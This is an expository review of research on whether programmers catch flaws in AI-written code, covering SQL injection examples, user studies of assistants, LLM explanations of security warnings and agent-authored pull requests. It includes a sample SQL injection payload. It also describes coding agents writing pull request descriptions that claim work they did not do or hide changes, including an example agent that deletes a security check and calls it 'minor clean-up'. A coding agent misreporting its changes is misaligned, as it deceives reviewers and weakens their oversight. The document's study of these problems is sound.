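Of the four kinds of understanding, knowledge of the subject has the clearest link to catching errors. The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, and Palod and colleagues' participants judged answers most accurately on problems they already knew how to solve. But the knowledge has to be relevant to the particular mistake. The doctors in the X-ray study knew enough to read the images but still accepted conclusions that didn't follow from the true details in a text.

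A user who can follow an explanation's wording can catch some errors, such as a contradiction within the text, but that isn't enough to notice a missing fact about how file paths work. There is no good evidence that feeling they understand an explanation protects users. Users who can do the task alone have something to compare the AI's answer with, but the architecture experiment measured only how using AI affected this ability, not whether the ability protected users from the AI's mistakes.

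Even the evidence that knowledge protects users is mostly indirect, because experienced people differ from beginners in more than what they know. They may also be more confident in overruling a machine. Researchers could test the effect of knowledge directly by teaching the relevant fact to a random half of the participants. For the file function, they could teach half of a group of new programmers what two dots mean in a path, then compare how many in each half accept the assistant's explanation.

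## Programmers writing security-sensitive code with AI

Programmers often find out quickly when AI-written code is wrong, because it crashes, fails a test or gives an odd result. Vulnerabilities rarely cause such symptoms, because ordinary use seldom triggers them. A programmer who checks only whether the code works therefore learns little about whether it is secure, and may rely on the assistant's explanation instead.

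### Code that works and is still insecure

Suppose a school wants a web page where visitors can add a student's name and age to a database. An assistant might write this JavaScript:

```
// Safe: the quotes make the database treat the name as plain text
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");
```

This code builds the database command by joining pieces of text. A parameterised version sends the command and the values separately, with question marks where the values belong:

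```
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

If a visitor enters "Ada" and "20", both versions add the same row, and a test that looks for that row passes either way. Now suppose a visitor enters this as the name:

```
Ada', 20), ('Eve', 99) -- 
```

In the first version, the apostrophe after "Ada" ends the quoted text early, so the database treats what follows as part of the command. It adds Ada, adds a second student called Eve, and ignores everything after the two hyphens. A similar entry could copy a password from another table into the list of students. The parameterised version stores the whole entry as one student's name.

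The comment is plausible because quotes do mark text in a database command, and the reasoning holds for any name without an apostrophe. A test with the name O'Brien would make the first version fail, but a programmer might see this as a minor bug rather than a sign of a vulnerability.

Flaws like this are still common in AI-written code. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that flagship models released between February and July 2026 wrote code that worked but failed a security test in 13 to 28 percent of attempts at security-relevant tasks. In BaxBench, an earlier benchmark that used complete web backends, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

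### Two early experiments with different results

The best-known evidence on how programmers write security-sensitive code with AI comes from two experiments with OpenAI's early Codex models. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, a series of short programming tasks. Thirty-three could ask an AI assistant questions, and 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and knew the tasks were about security.

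| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. On the database task, used in the example above, 12 of the 33 people with AI wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without it. The assistant often built its queries by joining strings. Perry and colleagues report p = .041, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about .07. When they combined all the tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, the effect of the assistant fell just short of significance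 (p = .056).

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those who had the assistant, people whose answers were secure trusted it less. On the folder task, average trust was 1.5 among people with secure answers and 4.0 among people with insecure ones, although the first group had only about four people. One participant trusted the assistant because "it used library functions", which doesn't mean it used them safely.

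One participant's work on the signing task illustrates why vulnerabilities are hard to catch. The assistant's code lacked an import statement and was insecure. The missing import caused an error message, so the participant fixed it. The security flaw caused no error, and the participant submitted the code after writing some tests and seeing them pass.

On the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only whether a path began with the right folder name, the same mistake as in the uploads function discussed earlier. People who avoided this mistake mostly knew about the problem already or had found it on the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that having an assistant may have made people less likely to search the web.

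Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reported a more reassuring result in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write the functions for a shopping list in C, where programmers manage memory themselves and a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite it. Half the students saw suggestions from a Codex model as they typed, usually no more than a few lines at a time.

The rate of severe weaknesses per line of code was at most 10 percent higher for students with suggestions than for the others (p = .04). This result narrowly missed significance when the researchers counted only functions that passed their tests (p = .06). Students with suggestions averaged 2.21 severe weaknesses per function, compared with 2.09 for the others. They wrote 60 percent of their code themselves, and that part contained 63 percent of their weaknesses, so the model's code was about as insecure as their own.

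In both groups, functions that passed the basic tests had about as many severe weaknesses on average as all functions that compiled. The passing functions averaged 2.24 with suggestions and 2.14 without. For example, one student accepted a suggestion that copied an item's description into a block of memory without checking that it would fit. The code passed the tests, but a long enough item name would have overwritten whatever came next in memory.

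### Why the results differ

Three of the five tasks used by Perry and colleagues were in Python and one was in JavaScript. These tasks often depended on choosing a safe method over a common unsafe one, such as using a parameterised query instead of building the query by joining strings. A person without AI could look up the safe method, while the assistant offered the unsafe one ready to use. In C, many weaknesses come from checks that programmers forget, with or without help. In a later article, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) acknowledges that a high error rate in both groups can hide a difference between them, and that for web backends "the answer could flip". The C task used by Perry and colleagues fits this account, since it was the only one of their tasks on which the assistant did not seem to make answers less secure.

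The experiments also differed in how people used the AI. A programmer who gets a suggestion of a few lines still has to write the rest of the function, while a complete answer can replace the programmer's own work. Students in one experiment had two weeks, which gave them more time to reconsider a suggestion than people in the other, who had two hours for all their tasks. One team measured security by the share of secure answers, and the other mainly by weaknesses per line. Neither experiment can separate the effects of these differences, and both were small enough that chance could explain part of the difference in their results.

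Both experiments tested access to an assistant, not explanations. The groups with AI received code and any comments the model wrote, while the other groups received neither. The greater confidence in the first experiment could have come from the comments, tidy-looking code or participants' belief that the AI knew more than they did. The results also provide little evidence about how secure current models' code is, because Codex was much weaker.

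### Comments beside the code

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) is the closest direct test of explanations. The researchers gave each of 173 programmers one of five JavaScript problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Participants first had up to ten minutes to solve the problem alone. They then saw a solution by ChatGPT, with or without comments, and had up to ten more minutes to revise their own code. They could run their code against ten hidden tests, and the researchers promised them a bonus for good work.

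The researchers measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled ChatGPT's. They counted identical lines and also used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs even when the names in them differ. Both measures ignored comments, so copying comments didn't raise a person's score. The researchers informally observed that many people did copy them.

Programmers who saw comments adopted more of ChatGPT's code (p = .027). The increase was about a third of a standard deviation, assuming the combined similarity score was standardised as usual. Li and colleagues had expected comments to matter less to experienced programmers, but found no sign of this (p = .92 for the interaction). Participants reported their own expertise, and a sample of this size could miss a moderate difference, so the result doesn't show that comments influence experts and beginners equally.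 Participants' stated attitudes to AI coding tools also didn't predict how much code they adopted, which is another reason not to judge reliance by trust ratings.

The problems were unrelated to security, and the experiment used only correct code, which the researchers had checked against all of LeetCode's tests. The result is therefore evidence that comments raise H, the acceptance of right answers. It doesn't establish whether comments also raise F, the acceptance of wrong answers, or whether programmers who read them are better at telling right code from wrong.

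There is some reason to expect comments to raise F as well. Li and colleagues cite research by Jürgen Börstler and Barbara Paech in which even poor comments made code seem more readable. If programmers adopt commented code because it seems clearer or more professional, a false comment could have the same effect as a true one. But a comment can also reveal a mistake. In the student database example, the claim about quotes might prompt a programmer to ask what happens when the name contains one. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving programmers secure and vulnerable versions of the same function, each with and without comments.

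### Showing the choices a model made

A comment usually justifies code that the assistant has already written. In *HILDE*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) instead tried showing programmers what else the model might have written. Language models write code in tokens, which are often just parts of words. At every step the model assigns probabilities to several possible tokens, but a programmer normally sees only the one it chose.

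HILDE, the researchers' coding assistant, works as follows:

1. One model writes the code, and HILDE keeps the most likely alternatives to each token.
2. The same model continues each alternative to the end of the line, to show what the code would have looked like.
3. A second model explains how each alternative differs from the original and rates how much the difference matters.
4. HILDE highlights the few places where the first model was uncertain and an alternative would significantly change what the program does.
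5. The programmer can open the alternatives at such a place, read the explanations and choose one. HILDE then rewrites the rest of the code to match.

HILDE includes the third step because probability alone is a poor guide to what needs checking. A model might spread probability across many possible variable names, yet assign high probability to an insecure function that appears often in its training data. HILDE's ratings make highlighting more likely where the choice affects security, although a model produces these ratings and they can be wrong.

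Eighteen programmers, mostly graduate students, completed two tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant used the same model and could show up to five complete versions of the code. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write vulnerable code. They asked participants to submit code they would be comfortable making public, but didn't tell them to focus on security.

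| | HILDE | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 |
| Deliberate security repairs | 30 | 12 |
| Seconds before accepting a suggestion | 76 | 36 |
| Seconds per task | 515 | 396 |
| Confidence in the solution (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Participants left 31 percent fewer vulnerabilities in their code with HILDE (p = .01). They also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion (p < .001), but reported no more mental effort. The difference in total time per task was just short of significant (p = .053). Participants passed the functional tests in 70 of 72 cases, so the test results were almost no help in identifying insecure programs.

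HILDE helped with password storage, for example. A website should use a deliberately slow method to scramble the passwords it stores, so that a thief who steals the database can't quickly try billions of guesses. The ordinary assistant suggested only SHA-256, which is fast, and every solution written with that assistant stored passwords insecurely. HILDE also listed slower methods such as scrypt and explained that they were harder to attack, so a programmer who had never heard of scrypt could learn that there was a choice.

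Some participants saw the same pattern in all five of the ordinary assistant's versions and wrongly took it for standard practice. The versions agreed because they came from the same model. Another participant saw both safe and unsafe ways to read a user's input and vaguely remembered that one of them was insecure, but still accepted the insecure one. Participants complained that they couldn't easily tell what the differences between versions meant. HILDE's explanations supplied that information.

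HILDE did not help with every flaw. In the folder task, participants often chose an alternative that stopped an attacker from using `..` to leave the folder. None chose the function that also handles symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. The only participant who fixed this problem did so with the ordinary assistant, after reading outside documentation. A list of alternatives can make programmers feel they have considered every option even when the right one is missing or hard to recognise.

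The experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because HILDE combined them with highlighting and an easy way to replace code. The researchers had also adjusted HILDE's instructions slightly towards security, which may have helped on tasks chosen for their security problems. Still, HILDE's explanations compared several options, as did the model-written explanations that helped people with LSAT questions. In both experiments, people could use the explanations to find a better answer as well as to judge the AI's first choice.

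### From writing securely to checking afterwards

HILDE gets programmers to think about security while the code is being written. In ordinary work with AI, they may leave it until later. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug, and all three tasks had security risks that the instructions didn't mention.

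None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it in the interview. (One passage of the paper puts the number at 12 of the 14.) Only two caught a security problem that the instructions hadn't pointed out. Several engineers compared the AI to a junior colleague whose work they needed to check, but they often didn't act on this view.

One of the two engineers had asked for code to update a user's profile. The AI's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different user ID. The engineer noticed this immediately, despite having less experience than some who missed security flaws. Once the code was finished, the other engineer asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI mentioned that attackers could overload the system, a risk the engineer hadn't considered.

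Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a query by hand has to decide how the student's name gets into the command, and may think of attackers at that moment. A programmer who asks an AI for "a page to add students" doesn't make that decision and can notice a security problem only by reading the resulting code. The review therefore becomes more important, and so does any description the AI attaches to a finished change.

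The study supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. It shows that these engineers mostly left security out of their prompts. But nobody did the tasks without AI, so there is no direct evidence that they would have thought of security sooner when writing by hand, and programmers wrote plenty of insecure code before AI assistants existed. The researchers found no clear pattern linking experience to catching unstated problems, but only two engineers caught any, which is too few to establish whether experience helps.

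Including security requirements in the prompt seems to help. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build 100 web applications each, once from an ordinary description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as parameterised queries and strong password storage. With the added paragraph, automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems, and the effect was similar for both agents. Andročec did not check whether attackers could exploit these problems, and scanners raise many false alarms.

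The added paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications relied on, partly because the agents added login systems to applications that had no users. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell by nearly half, but scanners reported more serious problems in the packages. A programmer who asks for secure code may therefore get better code but also more outside code to check.

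Reminders can also come from the tool. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave developers altered ChatGPT answers containing insecure code, such as an outdated way of storing passwords. Many developers trusted the code without checking it properly, but security prompts and warnings made them use it less often. This experiment used wrong answers, unlike the one with comments, but it tested warnings about the code rather than explanations supporting it.

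Some libraries are designed so that an insecure choice causes an error, so the programmer doesn't have to notice the risk in the model's code. Santos de Moura and colleagues asked models for code that checks the signature on a digital token, which websites use to confirm who a visitor is. They found that 73 percent of the working programs in the language Go were insecure, compared with 4 percent of those in Python. The insecure programs didn't specify which signing method they would accept. The Python library can't read a token until the programmer specifies a method, so omitting it causes an error instead of creating a working program with a vulnerability.

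## Explanations of security warnings and patches

Programmers miss many of the vulnerabilities in their own code, so companies also check it with static analysis tools. These tools' warnings are often terse and technical, and several research groups now use language models to explain them. These explanations give reasons to think code is flawed, unlike the comments and assurances discussed so far, which present it as sound.

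### Dismissing true warnings and acting on false ones

Suppose the programmer with the customer orders has repaired the sort column like this:

```
if column not in ("date", "price"):
    column = "date"
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? ORDER BY " + column
```

The first two lines replace anything other than "date" or "price", so a visitor can no longer add instructions to the query. A tool that flags every query built by joining text would still warn about the last line. A language model might then explain that the visitor chooses the column, the code pastes it into the command, and an attacker could use it to read other people's orders. That explanation would be right without the first two lines, and is wrong only because it omits them.

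A persuasive explanation makes a reviewer less likely to dismiss a true warning and leave a vulnerability in place, but more likely to act on a false one and change sound code. For example, suppose a tool gives 100 warnings and half of them are true:

| | Warning alone | With a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings dismissed, of 50 | 20 | 11 |
| False warnings acted on, of 50 | 15 | 25 |
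| Correct decisions, of 100 | 65 | 64 |
| d-prime | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The explanation leads to nine more repaired vulnerabilities and ten more needless changes, but it does not help the reviewer tell true warnings from false ones. If a missed vulnerability is much more harmful than a needless change, the reviewer is better off with the explanation. The same increase in acceptance would be harmful if the explanation justified vulnerable code.

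This advantage may not last. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), developers who see many false alarms start to ignore warnings. If each false alarm comes with a convincing explanation, they could eventually distrust the explanations too.

Acting on a false warning can also break working code, not just waste time. The same paper tested language models that revise their own code in response to a static analysis tool. On one set of tasks, 39 to 52 percent of the working programs that the tool flagged were secure. On BaxBench, the tool flagged a network setting that the task required, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave priority to the task. A server changed in this way may accept connections only from the machine it runs on, so it works in the programmer's own tests but fails once deployed.

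Dismissing a warning safely also takes more evidence than confirming one, because the reviewer has to rule out every input that might trigger the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) argues that a language model's explanation can't do this by itself. In its system, EVIDENT, the model picks out the relevant code and builds a small test setting around it. A conventional analysis program then checks every case in that setting, and EVIDENT drops the warning only if the program rules out the error. The system rediscovered a vulnerability that both a language model and human reviewers had overlooked.

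### Four kinds of explanation

*How vulnerability explanations help software practitioners confirm and fix code vulnerabilities* (Al Debeyan, Hall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies with practitioners. In coding exercises, 99 practitioners had to confirm that code labelled as vulnerable really was vulnerable, and then fix it. They saw four kinds of explanation: the vulnerable lines, the type of vulnerability, a short text and a long text.

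Participants were better at both confirming and fixing vulnerabilities with any of the four explanations. They did best with the short text, although they said they preferred the long one. *Towards robust software vulnerability detection* (Debeyan and Hall, 2025), a doctoral thesis that also reports on 99 practitioners, likewise found that the short text worked best, but found that practitioners preferred it. The preference is therefore less certain than the performance.

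These results can't show whether explanations lead practitioners to believe false warnings. The study's summary describes the task as confirming "a true positive vulnerability" and gives no results for safe code mislabelled as vulnerable. If every labelled example was vulnerable, the confirmation score measures only H, the share of true warnings that people accept. Someone who accepted every label without reading the code would get a perfect score, and an explanation that only made people more likely to agree would appear to help. To measure overreliance, the researchers would need to include safe code labelled as vulnerable and count how often people accepted the label.

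The improvement in fixing is better evidence that the explanations were useful, because agreeing that code is broken isn't enough to repair it. It also fits the view that explanations help by making checking easier. Even the vulnerable lines alone helped, though they contain no argument, because they show readers where to look, which may be most of the work in a long file.

A real tool may point to the wrong lines. Debeyan and Hall also compared the lines that influenced the output of LineVul, a machine-learning detector, with the lines that were vulnerable. They identified two biases in a widely used dataset of vulnerable code. If a detector gives a correct warning because of such a bias, a faithful explanation would highlight irrelevant code, and a developer who found nothing wrong there might dismiss the warning.

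Participants in the study by Al Debeyan and colleagues were also willing to accept a somewhat less accurate detector in return for richer explanations. Such a detector would give them more false alarms, a case the study appears to leave out. They would also miss more vulnerabilities, since a tool can't explain a flaw it doesn't report.

### Putting technical alerts into plain language

Several tools now turn the output of static analysis into plain language. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina et al., 2025) presents SAFE, a code editor add-on for developers with little security experience. SAFE sends GPT-4o the warning, the surrounding code and, where available, the path the data takes through the program. GPT-4o then explains the vulnerability's cause, consequences and fix at a beginner, intermediate or advanced level.

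Four experienced security trainers rated 90 percent of SAFE's explanations good or very good for accuracy. They thought the explanations would help beginners and intermediate developers more than the original messages did, but found some wordy, repetitive or too technical. No developers used SAFE to find or repair anything in this evaluation, so the evidence for helpfulness is expert opinion.

More seriously, the researchers noticed in their own first check that SAFE's explanations implied the code was vulnerable even when the warning was false. This is unsurprising, because the instructions tell GPT-4o that a tool has detected a vulnerability and ask it to explain the vulnerability. High accuracy ratings don't rule this problem out, because Johnson and colleagues defined accuracy as capturing the original warning and the meaning of the code, and an explanation can do both when the warning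 is mistaken.

Johnson and colleagues suggest having the model check each warning before explaining it. GPT-4o would have been poorly suited to this because, in their tests on a standard set of Java programs, 41 percent of the programs it called vulnerable were safe, though it found nearly all the vulnerable ones. For GPT-5, the figure was 22 percent. Even a better model could wrongly dismiss a true warning, so EVIDENT leaves the decision to dismiss a warning to a program that can rule out that error.

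*Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports* (Mamede, Campos and colleagues, 2025) measured what developers achieved. Its tool, SECGen, starts from the output of CodeQL, a widely used static analyzer. In one example, a function written in C creates a password in temporary memory and returns its address. The computer may reuse that memory as soon as the function ends, so the rest of the program could read something else. CodeQL's message is "May return stack-allocated memory from pwd." SECGen uses GPT-4o to expand this into a report on what is wrong, where it is, why it matters and how an attacker might exploit it, followed by a suggested repair and the reasons for it. Another program checks that each report contains the required elements in the right places, but not that they are true.

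The 25 participants, 14 of them graduate students, each worked on three programs of about 100 lines. All three programs had the same kind of flaw, in which the program used memory that was no longer valid. Each participant got one report from SECGen, one from CodeQL and one from AmazonQ, an AI assistant, without knowing which tool had produced each report.

| Outcome | SECGen compared with CodeQL | SECGen compared with AmazonQ |
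|---|---|---|
| Questions about the flaw answered correctly | No significant difference | About twice as many |
| Questions answered from the report | No significant difference | Somewhat more (p < .1) |
| Time for a correct repair | About a third less, by the paper's estimate | No correct repairs with AmazonQ |

The comparison with AmazonQ is mostly between right and wrong reports, because AmazonQ misidentified the flaw in two of the three programs and never suggested a correct repair. The comparison with CodeQL is a better test of the explanations, since SECGen explains CodeQL's own findings, and it showed no measurable gain in understanding. Yet 24 of the 25 participants said that plain-language explanations helped them understand the vulnerabilities. As in the experiments on feelings of understanding, people's sense of being helped is weak evidence that they learned more.

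The gain in speed is uncertain. Mamede and colleagues estimate that correct repairs took 211 seconds with SECGen and 105 seconds longer with CodeQL. But the standard error on the first figure is 275 seconds, and the same statistical model predicts a negative repair time for an inexperienced participant working on the second program. The repairs may have been better with SECGen, but the results table and the text contradict each other about which kind of faulty repair CodeQL's reports made more likely, and the effect is only borderline significant. SECGen's reports, unlike CodeQL's, also included a suggested repair, so any advantage may come from the suggested code rather than the explanation.

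SECGen's rewriting could also lose information. On the first program, which contained two instances of the flaw, CodeQL's report was correct but SECGen's was only partly correct. A developer who relied on SECGen's clearer report could have repaired less than CodeQL's alert required.

AmazonQ's mistakes give some evidence of how people handle wrong warnings. On the first program, only participants with some security experience noticed that AmazonQ's report was wrong. Four novices also caught AmazonQ's mistakes, but only after reading reports from the other two tools. Mamede and colleagues think the structure of the reports may have helped. A simpler possibility is that participants were looking for the same kind of flaw each time, so those who had already seen it in a correct report knew what to look for. Because every program was vulnerable, the experiment couldn't measure how often people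 would change safe code.

Seventeen professional developers tried DeepVulGuard on their own projects. The tool scans code in the editor, explains its alerts, suggests repairs and answers questions in a chat. Its models had done well on collections of known vulnerabilities, but ordinary projects also contain plenty of safe code, and false alarms and unsuitable repairs were so common that the tool was not yet practical for these developers. They knew their code and could judge whether an alert applied to it, which is harder for someone reading an unfamiliar program. The study had no comparison group that saw the same alerts without explanations, so it can't establish whether the explanations made false alarms easier to spot or more convincing.

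### When the claim is that a patch works

Reports like SECGen's contain an argument that the code is vulnerable and another that a suggested patch will remove the vulnerability. A reader who believes a false warning wastes some effort, but one who trusts a faulty patch leaves the vulnerability in place and may stop looking for it because the warning seems dealt with.

A patch can also fail in two ways, by leaving the vulnerability open or by closing it but breaking something else. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, cite an evaluation of ten patches generated by SeqTrans, an automatic vulnerability repair tool. Four were correct, three removed the vulnerability but introduced other errors, and three didn't remove it. All ten had seemed plausible in automatic testing.

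Papotti and colleagues asked 72 master's students to review patches for seven real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. More than half had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, though all received training first. For each vulnerability, the students saw four or five patches by different automatic tools. They rated each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong, and adopted one. Every patch had passed the available tests, so the students had to judge the code itself. The counts in the paper give these percentages:

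| Actual quality of the patch | Rated correct | Rated partially correct | Rated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (7 patches) | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| Wrong (17 patches) | 10% | 23% | 67% |

Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones and that code review can filter out bad patches. (They report that students identified 43 percent of wrong patches, which doesn't match the counts.) But the students rated most patches of every kind as wrong, and someone who rejected everything would identify every wrong patch. If only a rating of "correct" counts as acceptance, students accepted 22 percent of correct patches (H) and 10 percent of wrong ones (F), which gives a d-prime of about 0.5. The students could tell good patches from bad ones to some extent, but they were mainly very cautious.

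That caution disappeared when they had to choose a patch. For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch on offer, the students adopted a correct one 51 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent expected by chance. They especially favoured the patches by SeqTrans, the only specialised security tool among the seven. They didn't yet know which tool that was, so something about the code must have looked right to them. SeqTrans's patches accounted for 185 of 511 adoptions, and 140 of those 185 were wrong.

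In the second phase, the researchers told the students that one tool specialised in security and let them change their choices. This was true for some students, but the others were told it about a general-purpose tool. In both groups, more students adopted the patches labelled as coming from the security tool afterwards. Many of the changes did not improve the students' choices. Among students who received true information, 36 switches were from one wrong patch to another and 17 were from a correct patch to a wrong one. Papotti and colleagues attribute this to authority bias, the tendency to defer to a supposed expert.

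The experiment does not settle whether people respond differently to true and bogus claims of expertise. Students with the bogus information made a larger share of the switches available to them, but the statistical test was inconclusive. Following the true label would also usually have led to a wrong patch, since only one of SeqTrans's seven patches was correct. The students could not have known this, and preferring a specialised tool is sensible when such tools are usually better. Their mistake is easier to understand as misplaced confidence in the tool than as a failure to think.

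An explanation also makes claims about the code that a reader can check, which a label doesn't. One of the seven vulnerabilities was a loop that could run forever. Some students distrusted patches for it because the patches removed code that seemed necessary, but another student recognised that one such patch removed loops "that serve no purpose". Explaining why the program didn't need that code might have led more students to accept a correct patch. But a language model could write a similar explanation for a patch that deletes a security check.

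## Explanations attached to code changes under review

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit changes on their own. They submit each change as a pull request, with a description they also write. Unlike an explanation of a security warning, this description usually presents the code as sound, so a reviewer who believes a false description may approve code that contains a vulnerability.

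### How a description guides a review

Suppose the shop from the database example keeps the check that limits the sort column to "date" or "price" in its own file, `web/request.py`. An agent gets the task of letting customers sort by delivery date as well, and submits a pull request with this description:

```
Let customers sort their orders by delivery date

- orders/query.py: adds the new option (start here)
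- web/request.py: minor clean-up
- Tests: 12 added, all pass
- Security: customer names are passed as parameters
```

The old check rejected the new option, so the agent deleted the check. The sort column is unprotected again, but the deletion appears in the description only as "minor clean-up".

The reviewer learns from the first line what the change is for. They try the page, see the orders sorted by delivery date and correctly conclude that the new feature works. After reading the next line, they look at `orders/query.py`, where the few new lines look harmless. They then open the other file expecting a clean-up. The last line is true but concerns a different input, and it seems to rule out SQL injection before the reviewer has thought about the risk.

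A description can also direct a reviewer's attention to a flaw. If the agent had written "removes the sort-column check, which rejected the new option", the reviewer would have gone straight to it.

The evidence that reviewers follow such cues is indirect. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites research in which a file's position affected how much attention reviewers gave it and whether they found its defects. In one study it describes, about 45 percent of reviewers did not follow alphabetical order, often starting with large changes, tests or files connected to the description. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), an eye-tracking study, reviewers spent more time on the code when a patch carried a high-priority label, and gave more attention to the relevant functions when the label named a senior developer as the author.

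*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) studied 80,000 pull requests from 2019 or earlier, before coding agents existed. About 55 percent of the descriptions stated a purpose and a similar share explained the code, but only 6 percent suggested an order for reading the files. Pull requests whose descriptions explained the code had 12 to 20 percent higher odds of acceptance, while stating a purpose made no detectable difference. Authors who explain their code may also write better code, which could explain the difference, and acceptance doesn't show whether an explanation helped reviewers find defects. A thorough description is also weaker evidence of care when an agent writes it.

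### Descriptions that do not match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatched descriptions in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They gave each pull request a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × length fit + 0.4 × file fit + 0.3 × task fit

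Length fit measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. File fit measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. Task fit measures whether the description's wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406, or 1.7 percent.

They also read and classified 432 descriptions that partly or clearly failed to match the code. In 45.4 percent, the agent claimed work it hadn't done. Another 22.0 percent left out significant changes, and 18.8 percent consisted of placeholder or generic text.

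When the researchers compared the score with human judgments of 600 pull requests, about a quarter of those it flagged were not clearly mismatched, and it missed 45 percent of the clearly mismatched ones. It would probably also miss the shop's pull request, because the description has a sensible length, mentions tests that exist and uses the language of a new feature. So the 1.7 percent is not an estimate of how often agents make false claims about security.

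Projects accepted 28.3 percent of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0 percent of the others. This looks like evidence that reviewers notice false descriptions, but the figures for each agent suggest another explanation:

| Agent | Mismatched pull requests | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
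| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Copilot wrote 234 of the mismatched pull requests, more than half, and projects accepted only eight of them. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62 percent for mismatched pull requests and 82 percent for the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. For Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, the differences in acceptance could easily be due to chance.

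Many of Copilot's mismatched pull requests were probably unfinished attempts. In 74 percent of the Copilot mismatches that Gong and colleagues classified, the agent described work that was missing from the code. They advise reviewers to check whether a pull request contains any changes and look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer can reject an empty pull request without comparing it with its description.

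Mismatched pull requests were still accepted less often after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they didn't adjust for the quality of the code. An agent that loses track of its work may write both a false description and bad code, and a reviewer may reject the code without noticing that the description is false. Mismatched pull requests also received fewer reviews on average (0.42 compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 compared with 0.64). If reviewers had often noticed false claims and questioned them, these pull requests would probably have received more comments.

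Many of these pull requests may have had no human reviewer. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same collection, AIDev. They found no recorded review for 61 percent, only AI reviews for 23 percent, and a recorded review by a person for the remaining 16 percent. Someone may have read the others without leaving a record, but acceptance alone doesn't show that anyone did.

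In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers looked at the two at similar rates, reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of those by people. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent on pull requests by people.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that Codex used more headings and lists in its pull request descriptions than the other agents did. Its pull requests also had the highest acceptance rate, 82.6 percent, and the median time from opening to a final decision was 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds. A clear layout may speed up reading, but few people could review much code in 72 seconds. In many cases, the person who requested the change may have checked it before the pull request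 was opened, or accepted it unread. Codex also made smaller changes, and Watanabe and colleagues don't claim that the layout caused the faster decisions.

Acceptance rates also depend on which pull requests researchers include. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies based on AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about whether projects accept agents' changes more or less often than people's.

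### What reviewers say they require

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of these, 61.1 percent said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones, 27.6 percent said about the same, and 11.3 percent said less.

| Practitioners' answers | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
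|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
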